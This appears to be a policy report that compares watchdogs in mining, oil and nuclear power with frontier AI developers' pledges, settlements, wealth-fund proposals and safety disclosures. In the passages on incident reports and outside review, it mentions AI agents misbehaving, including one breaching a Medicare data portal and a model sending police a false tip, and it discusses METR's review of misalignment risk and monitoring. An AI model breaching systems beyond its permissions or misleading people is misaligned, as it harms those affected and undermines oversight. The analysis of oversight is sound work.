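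Prince William Sound has had no spill comparable to the Exxon Valdez since 1989. The Regional Citizens' Advisory Council cannot take all the credit, because double hulls and escorts made tankers safer, and the pipeline now carries only about a quarter as much oil as in 1988. There is less evidence about whether residents trust Alyeska, since the council's survival does not show that they do. More trust would not always be a good sign either, because the council was created to fight complacency and would be failing if it persuaded everyone to relax. More than thirty years after the spill, it was still publishing work on risks and safety culture at the Valdez terminal.

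### A watchdog that came before the mine

Ekati, Canada's first diamond mine, opened in the Northwest Territories in 1998. The Independent Environmental Monitoring Agency had started work the year before, under an agreement between the company and the federal and territorial governments. In the other four cases, oversight followed a disaster.

Indigenous governments and organisations choose four of the seven directors of the Independent Environmental Monitoring Agency. The two governments and the company that owns the mine jointly appoint the other three, after consulting the Indigenous governments. No director may work for the company or a government, according to the agency. The directors review the company's environmental reports and plans, commission outside experts when necessary, and make recommendations to the company and its regulators. The company has to give reasons if it rejects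 a recommendation.

The mine's owner pays for all this. The directors approved a core budget of 727,310 Canadian dollars for 2020–21 (Independent Environmental Monitoring Agency, *106th Board Meeting Summary of Discussion*, 2020). Dominion, the owner at the time, had given them a list of the documents it expected to submit that year, which helped them estimate the cost of the reviews.

The agency has outlasted several owners. The current one, Burgundy Diamond Mines, was still sending its yearly report to the agency as well as to regulators in October 2025, according to the covering letter to its *Ekati Diamond Mine* (2025). But a right to see data is less useful when a company lacks the staff to produce them. In July 2026, Burgundy cited staffing problems when it asked for more time to deliver its wildlife report for 2025. The Government of the Northwest Territories' *Extension request granted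 for the 2025 Wildlife Management and Monitoring Report* (2026) extended the deadline to the end of August.

The nearby Diavik diamond mine has a similar watchdog, which the mine's owner also funds. After production ended, the Northwest Territories' environment minister considered closing the watchdog, which would end the company's duty to pay for it. A member of the territory's Legislative Assembly pointed out that some of the Indigenous groups represented on the watchdog have little capacity to scrutinise the mine alone. The groups disagreed about its future, according to CBC's *Indigenous parties differ over future of Diavik Diamond Mine watchdog* (2026). The Tłı̨chǫ government supported closing it by March 2027, while the watchdog's chair, from the Łutsel Kʼe Dene First Nation, wanted long-term monitoring. Damage can outlast production, as at Panguna, so a watchdog needs funds that do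 not depend on the mine's output.

### A respected water study and a revolt

Yanacocha, in northern Peru, was the largest gold mine in Latin America. Newmont owned just over half of it and later tried to develop the Conga mine nearby. In June 2000, a truck working for Yanacocha spilled mercury along a road through Choropampa and two other towns, and many people fell ill. Local groups complained to the ombudsman (CAO) of the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's private-sector lender, which owned 5% of the mine. In September 2001, the ombudsman convened a dialogue table, or *mesa*. More than 50 organisations joined, and the mine had a seat on the *mesa*'s board.

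The table began with an independent study of the mine's effects on water. CAO's *Building Consensus* (2021) describes measures meant to make the study trustworthy. Researchers were ineligible if they had worked directly for the mining industry, had direct connections with environmental groups or had previous professional relationships in Peru. The mine paid for the study through an account that the ombudsman controlled.

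Both sides distrusted the chosen firm, Stratus Consulting. Some residents assumed it was friendly with Newmont because both came from Colorado, while the mine suspected an environmentalist bias. Community volunteers therefore watched the scientists take samples, to make sure nobody tampered with them.

Stratus spent months negotiating for the mine's maps, reports and earlier measurements, and the ombudsman threatened several times to abandon the study. The mine eventually supplied the material but did not let Stratus take samples on its property. Stratus had to rely on samples from outside the boundary and on the mine's own figures for the water it discharged, much as an outside evaluator might have to rely on an AI developer's own test results. CAO argues that this did not weaken the study technically, because the study concerned effects outside the mine. That is reasonable for streams,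 but Stratus also could not test groundwater directly, and residents had worried about groundwater too.

In October 2003, Stratus reported that water quality had declined close to the mine, putting aquatic life at risk in some streams, and that some irrigation canals had less water. But it found no immediate danger to people, livestock or crops, and the city of Cajamarca had not lost any of its supply. The ombudsman later commissioned an evaluation of the dialogue table, based on 70 interviews. The *Report of the Independent Evaluation of the Mesa de Dialogo y Consenso* (Rodríguez, Arensberg and colleagues, 2005) found that the water study was widely respected for its technical quality and objectivity.

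Yet within a year there was a revolt over Cerro Quilish, a hill that many residents considered an important source of the city's water. In 2002, the mine had said that it would not exploit the hill for at least five years, and a Newmont representative had said publicly that it needed a "social license to operate" to keep expanding. Two years later, the mine obtained a permit to explore the hill and moved in equipment. Although exploring is not mining, many members of the dialogue table thought the company had broken its word. In September 2004, more than 10,000 people protested, and roads were impassable for ten days. The company apologised, asked the government to withdraw the permit and removed Quilish from its reserves.

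The water study could not settle this dispute because the table had decided to exclude future mines from the study. This kept speculation out of the findings, but it also excluded the plan people feared most. Better data might not have been enough, since residents also objected to what they saw as the company's arrogance. During the protests, the table did little more than call for peace and dialogue. The city council withdrew, saying that the table favoured the mine.

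Regular monitoring had barely begun when the revolt broke out, so the case is weaker evidence against monitoring than it first appears. Scientists started sampling in July 2004 and first presented their results in a village in March 2005. CAO (2021) reports that a resident there said nobody had taken the time before to explain the water and answer questions. Others asked how anyone could know what the mine discharged when the scientists were away.

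Even the volunteers who observed the sampling had trouble convincing people. When one of them said on the radio that some streams contained trout, the host asked how much the mine was paying. Several environmental groups had refused to join the table because they thought it was too close to the mine, so the people best placed to vouch for the table's findings were attacking it.

The table cost about $300,000 a year, an amount a very large mine could lose in two and a half hours of delay. Yanacocha and the International Finance Corporation had agreed in principle to keep paying for the monitoring. But Yanacocha had never clearly committed in writing to resolving disputes through the table, and people suspected some of the table's members of having private agreements with the mine. A meeting to elect a new president in October 2005 broke up without a result. The ombudsman then withdrew, and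 the office closed in April 2006 with no system for carrying out the study's recommendations.

The government used outside experts again at Conga, commissioning Fernández Rubio, López García and Martins Carvalho in January 2012 to review the part of the environmental impact study on water (Fernández Rubio et al., 2015). But construction had already begun, so opponents had good reason to doubt that the decision was still open.

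### The dam that an inspector had passed

On 25 January 2019, a dam holding tailings, the crushed rock and water left over from mining, collapsed near Brumadinho, Brazil, and killed 270 people. The dam's owner, the mining company Vale, had hired the Brazilian arm of TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company, which had certified the dam as stable the year before.

The Global Industry Standard on Tailings Management followed in August 2020. The mining industry association ICMM, the United Nations Environment Programme and a network of investors convened the experts who wrote it. Under its 77 requirements, a company must make a named executive accountable for its dams, publish information about them, and have independent engineers review their safety. ICMM's members promised to comply by August 2023 for dams whose failure would do the most harm, and by August 2025 for the others.

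The standard requires much more of a company than a single certificate, but it does not fully remove the conflict of interest seen at Brumadinho. The company still chooses and pays the reviewing engineers, who advise its own executive and cannot order the company to close a dam. The company must consult the people who live below the dam, but they do not appoint the engineers. This arrangement is more like industry-run inspection in nuclear power than the citizens' council in Alaska.

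It will be hard to tell whether the standard has made dams safer, because serious failures are rare. Suppose the standard reduced them from three a year worldwide to two. It would take about 20 years of records from before the change and 20 from after it for that difference to be statistically significant. People living below a dam cannot wait that long, so they have to judge the overseers by their independence and powers.

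### Juukan Gorge and the claim of rebuilt trust

Rio Tinto had legal permission when it blasted the rock shelters at Juukan Gorge in Western Australia on 24 May 2020 to expand an iron ore mine. People had used one of the shelters at least 46,000 years ago. The traditional owners are the Puutu Kunti Kurrama and Pinikura people (PKKP). The destruction caused such anger that Rio Tinto's chief executive and two other senior executives lost their jobs.

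Rio Tinto then commissioned the consultancy ERM to audit how it protected cultural heritage at 37 sites. The audit found 81 cases in which the company had not met the required standard and made 144 recommendations, according to Mining Weekly's *Cultural audit leaves room for improvement at Rio*. Reuters reports that about half of the sites had no heritage plan, or had one that was out of date or had critical gaps. Rio Tinto chose the auditor and published these findings, so an auditor hired by a company can still criticise it.

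Rio Tinto and the PKKP reached a non-binding agreement in 2022 and a full one in May 2025 that covers all of the company's iron ore operations on PKKP land. The two sides must now work together from before exploration until a mine closes. They agree on protections, such as buffers around important sites, which must go into a heritage plan before work can proceed. Jordan Ralph, the PKKP Aboriginal Corporation's chief heritage officer, said mining companies used to consult properly only after they had spent heavily on a plan and told investors how much ore they could mine, which made the plan very expensive to change (Torre, 2025, *PKKP Aboriginal Corporation strikes agreement with Rio Tinto*).

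The agreement also includes the principle of free, prior and informed consent, under which people can refuse a project before it starts. The public announcements do not cover what would happen if the PKKP refused and Rio Tinto still wanted to go ahead. Until such a dispute occurs, it is hard to know whether the principle gives the PKKP a veto.

The claim that trust has been rebuilt comes partly from Rio Tinto itself. In 2021, the company said it had been "working hard to rebuild trust", and the announcement of the 2025 agreement on its website included the phrase "lasting and trusted partnership". A statement by Burchell Hayes, a PKKP leader, is better evidence. He said the two sides had made "significant progress in rebuilding our relationship", and that it was now where it should have been 14 years earlier. But Hayes was announcing an agreement that PKKP leaders had just negotiated, and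 other PKKP people may be less satisfied.

A survey of Pilbara residents before the blast found that Rio Tinto rated well compared with other resource companies but suffered from a lack of trust, according to Pilbara News' *Pilbara survey highlights miner trust, leadership issues*. CSIRO's *Attitudes toward mining* reports that Australians' average trust in the mining industry rose from 2.8 out of 5 in 2014 and 2017 to 3.1 in 2024, so the destruction of the shelters does not seem to have done lasting damage to the industry's national reputation. But the national average is very weak evidence of whether the PKKP trust Rio Tinto, because a small group can feel betrayed without affecting it.

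An agreement with one people also protects only that people's land. Rio Tinto owns 55% of a venture that plans to mine copper beneath Oak Flat, an Arizona site sacred to the Western Apache. Monash Lens' *Moral lessons unlearned* argues that the project undermines the company's claim to have learned from Juukan Gorge, and proposes giving wronged communities enough shares to influence who sits on the board. The criticism is fair, although the change seems to have spread within Australia. Rio Tinto signed an interim agreement with the Ngarlawangga people (Arnoldi, 2026, *Rio Tinto signs new interim agreement with native group*), and in November 2026 it renegotiated its terms with the Yinhawangka people.

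### Why some watchdogs last

The Alaskan council and the Ekati agency both have secure funding, access to data, and members chosen mainly by the affected people, and the companies they oversee must respond to their advice. Yanacocha's dialogue table had some funding and data, but neither was guaranteed. Its members included the mining company but not the mine's fiercest critics, and the company did not have to act on the table's findings or even bring disputes to it.

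Both lasting bodies have all four features, so these cases cannot show which feature matters most. Their governments may matter as much as their design. Regulators in Alaska and Canada can turn good advice into a binding condition, which would also explain how a watchdog can work without a veto of its own. In Peru, by contrast, Rodríguez and colleagues describe a mining ministry so short of technical staff that it had until recently contracted out environmental audits to small firms, which seldom had the skills or resources to do them properly. People at Quilish did not trust the authorities to stop the company, so they stopped it themselves by blocking the roads.

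Company funding does not seem to prevent an oversight body from lasting, since the companies pay for both of the bodies that did. It matters more whether the company can withhold the money or choose who receives it. The way members are chosen would be the hardest feature for an AI developer to copy, because it has no equivalent of a host town.

A government can also demand oversight before it approves a project. The company behind the Ekati diamond mine accepted a watchdog while it still needed approval to build. Alyeska, by contrast, was already shipping oil when it rejected a citizens' group, and it accepted one only after the Exxon Valdez spill.

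## What AI developers have offered the public and how it was received

Frontier AI developers have offered openness, benefit sharing and independent oversight, as oil and mining companies did before them. Few of these offers are binding. Nobody appears to have measured whether any of them increased trust in the developer, so the table instead records what critics, officials and voters said or did.

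| Offer | Does it bind? | Who enforces it | Documented response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying data centres' power costs | Only where a contract or regulator's order repeats the promise | Utilities and their regulators | Critics called the national pledge largely meaningless |
| Community benefits agreements | Mostly | Usually the local government | Officials describe growing opposition to data centres in general |
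| Anthropic's copyright settlement | Yes | A federal court | The main US authors' organisation welcomed it |
| A public fund holding AI shares | No | Nobody yet | Support in polls, objections from left and right |
| Safety frameworks and system cards | Partly, under California law | The state's attorney general | Outside reviewers found important gaps |
| Incident reports | Partly, under the same law | The same | Officials objected to delays |
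| Access for outside evaluators | Mostly not | Nobody | Evaluators agreed with some company claims and criticised others |

### Promises about electricity bills

In February 2026, Anthropic promised to cover the increases in consumers' electricity prices that its data centres cause. Anthropic's *Covering electricity price increases* attributes such increases to the new power lines or substations that data centres often require, and to the extra demand, which pushes up the price of electricity for everyone. Under the terms quoted in Willison (2026), *Covering electricity price increases from our data centers*, Anthropic would pay for all the necessary grid upgrades and try to bring enough new generation online to match its demand. Where it could not, it would work with utilities and outside experts to "estimate and cover" the effect on prices.

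A substation's cost is on an invoice, but a data centre's effect on electricity prices has to be estimated by comparing actual prices with what they would have been without it. Suppose a region's households buy 10 million megawatt-hours a year at a wholesale price of $50 per megawatt-hour. The developer owes $5 million if the experts think the price would otherwise have been $49.50, and $20 million if they think it would have been $48. Residents would have more reason to believe the figure if a regulator chose the experts.

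The White House arranged a broader promise the following month. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge on 4 March, according to Power Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades*. Anthropic did not sign. The signatories promised to build, procure or fund enough generation for their data centres and to pay for the grid connections. TechInformed adds that they would pay the rates agreed with utilities whether or not they used the electricity. Without that clause, a utility might build a power station for a data centre that never opens and then charge households for it.

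The pledge is voluntary. Perkins Coie, a law firm, notes that it contains no means of enforcement and leaves companies and regulators to work out who pays for what. A vice president of the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, told The Washington Times (2026) that the pledge was "vague and largely meaningless", because companies could opt out or hide their data centres' true effects.

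By July, the administration was already claiming success. The White House's *President Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge Secures American AI Dominance, Protects Consumers* (2026) put the pledge's coverage at 80% of the power delivered to US homes and businesses, and 263 million people. Those figures measure how widely the pledge applies, not its effect on bills. The billions in savings reported for Michigan are projections, but they come from agreements between the utility DTE Energy and two technology companies, Google and Oracle. Such agreements could make the pledge binding.

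The pledge is a reasonable offer by the standards of the mining cases. It compensates people for a specific harm, and it protects households that campaign against the data centre as well as those that support it. But it has not quietened the opposition. Quinnipiac's poll, about two weeks after the signing, still found most Americans against a local data centre, and opponents won nearly every local vote in November. Many of those voters may never have heard of the pledge, and cheaper electricity does not reduce noise.

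### Ten agreements with local governments

A town can get firmer promises by putting them in a contract. The Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground* compares ten agreements between local governments and data-centre developers, and names no frontier AI developer as a party. Only the agreement in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, is called a community benefits agreement. Non-disclosure agreements often cover the negotiations, and the researchers needed public records requests to obtain some of the contracts, according to the federation's *How We Found Eight Data Center Community Benefit Agreements*.

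The table shows the six with the clearest payments to the community.

| Place | What the developer pays | What the local government gives |
|---|---|---|
| Lancaster, Pennsylvania | $20.25 million | No tax break in the agreement |
| St. Louis, Missouri | Almost $16 million | No tax break |
| Cedar Rapids, Iowa | $18 million | Tax rebates of about $529 million over 20 years |
| Festus, Missouri | $45 million | 75–100% off the tax on equipment for 25 years |
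| Warrenton, Missouri | About $79 million | 75% off most taxes on equipment for at least 15 years |
| Frederick County, Maryland | More than $110 million | A freeze on zoning rules during construction |

In Cedar Rapids, the developer gets back about $29 in tax for every $1 it puts into the $18 million community fund, so the fund is a small part of the bargain. The city may still come out ahead, since it expects up to $1 billion in property tax before the rebate and might have received none if the developer had gone elsewhere. The Federation suggests that a fund offered in exchange for a tax break should receive at least as much as the break is worth. The Cedar Rapids fund falls far short of that, while the Lancaster and St. Louis funds have no tax break to offset.

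The agreements differ just as much in how easily a town could enforce them. A letter of credit secures Lancaster's money, so a bank has to pay if the developer doesn't. The same agreement caps water use at 20,000 gallons a day but sets no decibel limit for noise, and it allows noise complaints only once every two years. In Pima County, Arizona, the sums are projections, the developer has sole discretion over the spending, and the county cannot ask a court to make the developer keep its promises. DeKalb, Illinois, has to let the developer review public records requests and propose redactions.

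The Federation concludes that none of the agreements contains binding job requirements, but its own descriptions seem to contradict this. The developer in Warrenton, Missouri, must create 70 jobs or pay more in place of tax, and El Paso, Texas, can cut its tax rebate if the developer creates fewer than 50. Fifty jobs is a small number for El Paso's rebate, which the city and county value at about $110 million in the first phase, or $2.2 million a job.

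Frederick County, Maryland, has the largest fund and the most worrying history. Residents were due to vote on a 2,614-acre zone for data centres, but the state's supreme court blocked the referendum. The county then negotiated an agreement under which any later county action that restricts the project automatically counts as a breach. If a newly elected council reversed the approval, as one did in Warrenton, Virginia, the county could have to pay damages.

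Most of these deals give residents much less of a hearing than Waihi's independent panel did, and the town would get the funds only if it agreed, which makes them bribes by the test suggested for mining. Other terms look more like compensation. In Festus, people living within 1,000 feet of the site can sell their homes through a buyout programme, although owners just beyond that limit will have the same grievance as those just outside the boundary at Waihi.

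Several of the Federation's interviewees had seen complaints about noise or air pollution turn, within a year, into opposition to data centres of any kind. The interviews do not show whether towns with agreements became more accepting than towns without them. Researchers could find out by surveying residents before and after a deal, alongside residents of a similar town that had none.

### Paying authors for their books

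The most concrete payment so far for training data came from a lawsuit. In June 2025, federal judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that the company could lawfully train its models on books it had bought, but could not keep a library of pirated copies. Anthropic agreed that September to pay $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims. The settlement covers about 480,000 books and pays roughly $3,000 for each before legal fees. The author and publisher normally share that payment. Anthropic also has to destroy the pirated files.

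A court supervises the payments from Anthropic's settlement, which makes it the most binding of the companies' offers. Recipients do not have to say anything favourable about Anthropic. The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, called the settlement an excellent result. Judge Alsup approved it only after making the lawyers explain how authors would learn of it and claim their money.

The settlement resolves only a small part of the complaint about training data. A book qualified only if its copyright had been registered in time, which excludes most of what people have written on the internet, as well as the illustrator whose drawings a model copied from her website. Authors also gained no power to refuse the use of their work in future. Under Alsup's ruling, a developer that buys a second-hand copy of a novel can train on it without asking the novelist. The settlement therefore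 provides a remedy for the piracy but not for the lack of consent. There does not seem to be a survey of how many of the authors who received money objected to each.

### A share in the companies

OpenAI's largest offer, a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen "a stake in AI-driven economic growth", is still only an idea. *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, the company's policy paper of April 2026, describes its proposals as "intentionally early and exploratory". According to details quoted in Gardels, *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, the fund would hold a range of long-term investments, both in AI companies and in companies that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI's paper leaves policymakers and AI companies to work out where the money would come from.

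In the summer, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5% of the company. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted every leading US developer to put the same share into a fund like the Alaska Permanent Fund. None of the other developers had said it would do so. The talks were at an early stage, and a deal might need an act of Congress.

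Altman had once suggested something much bigger, a yearly tax of 2.5% of large companies' market value, payable in shares. A fund that kept those shares would own about 5% of each company after two years and nearly 40% after twenty.

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill on 18 June 2026 that would make the largest AI companies pay a one-time 50% tax in stock, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president from a bipartisan list and confirmed by the Senate, would manage the shares and use their votes to block decisions that hurt the public. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders also asks for equal representation on each company's board.

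The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, points out that the companies would have to issue new shares to pay the tax. To give the public half ownership, a company with 100 shares would issue another 100 and receive nothing for them. An investor who had owned 10% would now own 5%. Leddy, in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*, explains that the bill covers businesses with more than $200 million in receipts from AI, including data centres and advanced robotics. Companies such as Google would have 90 days to separate their AI business from the rest.

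The two plans would pay very different amounts. The table assumes 340 million people and a yearly payout of 5% of the fund. The middle row applies Altman's percentage to all the companies in Sanders's estimate. Together, those companies must be worth $14 trillion if half their combined value is $7 trillion.

| Plan | Value of the fund | Value per person | Yearly payment per person |
|---|---|---|---|
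| 5% of OpenAI, valued at $852 billion | $42.6 billion | $125 | $6 |
| 5% of all the companies in Sanders's estimate | $700 billion | $2,060 | $103 |
| 50% of the same companies | $7 trillion | $20,600 | $1,030 |

Sanders's payment of $1,030 is about 160 times the $6 a year that OpenAI's stake alone would provide. His percentage is ten times larger, and the rest of the difference comes from including many more companies. Six dollars a year is too little for most people to notice, let alone to change what they think of OpenAI, while $1,030 is about what Alaska paid in 2026.

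The $350 billion a year is also less certain than it looks, because fast-growing companies seldom pay large dividends and the fund would probably have to sell shares to raise the money. Sanders's office also says that if the companies fall in value, they will bear the losses and the government will not. The government would not owe anyone money, but a fund that owned half of the companies would bear half of the loss, and people's payments would shrink as a result.

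### Objections from property and investment

Sanders justifies the tax by arguing that the companies took their training data from the public "without permission, without acknowledgment, without compensation". In the terms used for mining, he argues that perceived expropriation by the companies gives the state a right to expropriate them. This link was only a hypothesis in the research on oil. His bill shows that a politician will make the argument, though it has not yet persuaded many colleagues. The Center Square, a news service, found no cosponsors listed the day after he introduced the bill.

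The law professor Ilya Somin rejects the inference in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). He argues that the plan breaches the US constitution, which bars the government from taking private property without just compensation. In his view, calling the seizure a tax would not make it constitutional, or the government could take half of anybody's house the same way. He adds that almost everything people make draws on earlier knowledge, so Sanders's reasoning would justify confiscating nearly anything. If developers did steal creative work, Somin thinks the victims should sue them for damages, because a public fund would pass the proceeds to people whose work nobody copied.

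Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, the law professors whose article inspired the bill, reply in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* that a tax need not be in cash, citing a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells. The case supports their point about the form of payment but doesn't address Somin's main objection, which is about control. A business could pay in shells and still run itself, but a developer could not do so after handing over half its votes. Somin's own remedy, lawsuits, also has a gap. The *Bartz* settlement shows that lawsuits can win money for authors whose books were pirated, but under the ruling that preceded it, an author whose book the company had bought would get nothing.

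Alaska avoided this dispute because the state already owned the oil. According to Leddy, Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute says the same of Norway. Sanders and Somin disagree about whether the public owns any part of an AI model, so calling the payment an Alaskan-style dividend doesn't settle the question.

The economic objection is that investors would anticipate the tax. The economist Phillip Magness told The Center Square that it could drive companies abroad, and that the valuations behind the $7 trillion would fall if the bill passed. The second point seems hard to dispute, because new companies would also owe the tax once they passed $200 million in revenue. An investor who would pay $10 million for a stake in a promising start-up today might therefore offer closer to $5 million. In Vernon's obsolescing bargain, a government demands better terms after a company has invested,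 and the bill would write that demand into law beforehand. Moving abroad would be harder than Magness implies for a company that needs American customers and data centres, and the bill has rules for companies that reincorporate overseas.

### Would a government shareholder regulate gently?

President Trump has said that a public stake "would be a beautiful thing", and the idea's supporters in the industry had 1–5% in mind (Axios, *Trump*, 2026). At a June meeting with Sanders, Altman agreed that the public should have equity but could not support 50% (Cappelletti and Kim, *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking about public*, 2026).

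That much agreement made other people suspicious. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, by the security technologist Bruce Schneier and a co-author, argues that a government that owns shares in AI companies profits when they grow, and so has a reason to relax rules and suppress competition. It cites Norway, whose wealth fund owns large stakes in oil companies and does not seem to have made them greener. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that the developers may be seeking insurance against regulation. According to Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, who usually has little in common with these critics, also warned against government stakes, but his concern was that they might lead to nationalisation.

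A public stake in AI companies does create an incentive not to restrain them, but the strength of that incentive depends on the size of the stake. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that 2% of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion. The US government spends more than that in a week. A $7 trillion stake would create a much stronger incentive, particularly once every voter received $1,000 a year from it. Compared with OpenAI's plan, Sanders's would give the public far more power to restrain the companies, but also far more reason to leave them alone.

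Norway is weaker evidence than Schneier's essay implies. The Norwegian state also taxes oil heavily and owns most of the country's largest oil company, so nobody can tell how much its shares in foreign oil companies have influenced its policy. The tax on data centres' energy use that the essay prefers would create a similar temptation, because a government that relied on the revenue would not want data centres to use less energy.

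Bearer-Friend and Polcz think the main danger is voluntary deals, which they describe as "AI companies bribing Trump to stall regulation". A developer could negotiate the terms in private and offer non-voting shares, and a later administration could cancel the deal. OpenAI's offer could be read this way, because the 5% stake was reported six days after the company had delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. But Altman first suggested a government stake in early 2025, so the delay cannot have been his original motive.

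If it passed, Sanders's bill would pay everyone equally under a public law, as Alaska does. OpenAI's proposal could do the same, but only after Congress had made it law and someone had decided who would fund the payments. Keeping the shareholder separate from the regulator would also help. Sanders's commission separates these roles poorly, because he wants it to vote on the same decisions that a safety agency would regulate.

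### Safety documents and their gaps

Developers publish more than most mining companies did before the EITI. In a safety framework, a company states which abilities would make a model dangerous, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and which safeguards it will have in place before building or releasing such a model. Anthropic published the first in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. A system card accompanies a particular model and reports how it performed in tests.

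Each company normally writes its own safety framework, decides whether a model has crossed one of its thresholds, and can change the thresholds later. OpenAI's 2025 revision allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. California's law SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it and report serious safety incidents to the state, but it does not set a level of safety that models must meet. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

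Incident reports test a company's openness more than other disclosures do, because they cover events it would rarely choose to discuss. Fortune counted 19 cases of misbehaving AI agents that OpenAI had published by mid-October 2026. The people affected mostly complained that they had heard too late. Australia's government learned in September that an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare data portal in June, and police in Philadelphia objected that Anthropic took two months to report a false tip from one of its models. Nigeria's missing billions suggested that admitting bad news can help when people see a remedy. A late report gives them less chance to find one and adds another grievance.

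Redactions are harder to judge from outside, because a reader cannot know whether the missing passage was dangerous or merely embarrassing. Companies have good reasons to withhold some details, including instructions that would help an attacker, and SB 53 lets them do so if they describe and justify what they remove. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, has seen some of the missing material. In November 2026, it published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

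### Who checks the developers

METR had reviewed Anthropic's safety claims a month earlier, in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of the company's safeguards or training. But it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

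The review also shows why access matters. Anthropic let METR see examples that were redacted from the public version, and they led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic deserves some credit for showing the examples to a critic, unlike Yanacocha, which kept scientists from taking samples on its property. The public still has to take METR's word for what the examples contained.

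| Arrangement | Who pays | What the evaluators see | Can they stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's reviews | Mostly donors | What the developer agrees to show | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | Taxpayers | Models, largely by voluntary agreement | No |
| Proposed frontier AI audits | Not settled | Non-public information, under secure conditions | Only if a regulator acts on the result |

METR has said that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free use of their models. This is better than the arrangement at Brumadinho, where the dam's owner hired the inspector. But METR still depends on developers for access, and a developer that disliked a review could decline to take part in the next one. Alyeska cannot do that to its citizens' council, because a contract and a federal law protect the council's position.

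*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes a more regular system, in which outside auditors would use secure access to non-public information to verify developers' claims about safety and security. It defines four levels of assurance, from an audit of limited duration to continuous checks designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. If the level were stated, the public would at least know how thorough the audit was. However, if developers hire and pay the auditors, the auditors will have the same conflict of interest as at Brumadinho. An auditor who finds a problem will also still need somebody with the power to act on it.

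Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were unavailable worldwide for most of June 2026, under the first US export controls ever applied to an AI model. Bearer-Friend and Polcz want far more public control of the industry, but they describe this intervention as unpredictable and opaque.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation in November that would place evaluators inside frontier developers and let the government block risky training. If Congress agreed, this would supply the missing power to block training, but it would not give the affected public a part in choosing the evaluators. Authors' societies, unions and local councils in areas with data centres could each nominate someone, much as fishing and tourism groups do for the citizens' council at Prince William Sound.

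## How accidents changed safety rules in nuclear power, chemicals and oil

Amodei's proposal would let the US government block dangerous training before a disaster. In nuclear power, chemicals and offshore oil, the big changes to US safety practice came after disasters, when the public had turned against whole industries and not only the companies at fault. Public anger got each industry to respond, but how much safer the industry became seems to have depended more on what could happen to a company that ignored the response.

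### Why reactor owners inspect each other

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor's core melted. Little radiation escaped, but utilities' share prices fell across the country, as Barnett and King recount in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008).

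The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year. Executives from Duke Power and Salt River Project led the group that planned it, according to a volume published by the National Academies. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes how INPO worked, based on more than a hundred interviews. Safety practices before the accident had been appalling, and Rees credits INPO with much of the change that followed.

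INPO sends a team to every plant about every two years. The teams include experienced staff on loan from other utilities, who are hard to mislead. INPO covered 104 reactors at 66 sites, run by 26 companies, when a presidential commission considered it as a model for the oil industry, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. INPO also gathers the industry's chief executives in a closed session once a year and shows them a ranking of plants from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, so executives with plants near the bottom have to face the peers those plants put at risk.

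The founding chairman of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) said that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee", because an accident at any plant would affect them all. This is partly because the Price-Anderson Act, as the commentator Reddy explains, makes all reactor owners contribute if an accident costs more than the operator's own insurance covers. If the excess were $1 billion, split among 104 reactors, each reactor's share would be about $9.6 million, and a company with four reactors would pay about $38 million for somebody else's mistake. The utilities' own property insurer also considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums, so a poor rating costs a plant money even if nothing goes wrong.

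However, shared liability cannot explain the change by itself. Congress added the shared payments in 1975, four years before the accident, and they did not stop the practices that appalled Rees. The accident convinced executives that the financial risk they already faced was real.

Unlike INPO, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can close a reactor. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox use Rees's description of the commission as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" to explain why nuclear self-regulation worked. They report that INPO had twice shown the commission its assessment of a plant. The commission then made its own inspection, and in one case it ordered a shutdown. Although there were only two cases, they let other executives see what might happen to them.

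### Better reactors and a doubtful public

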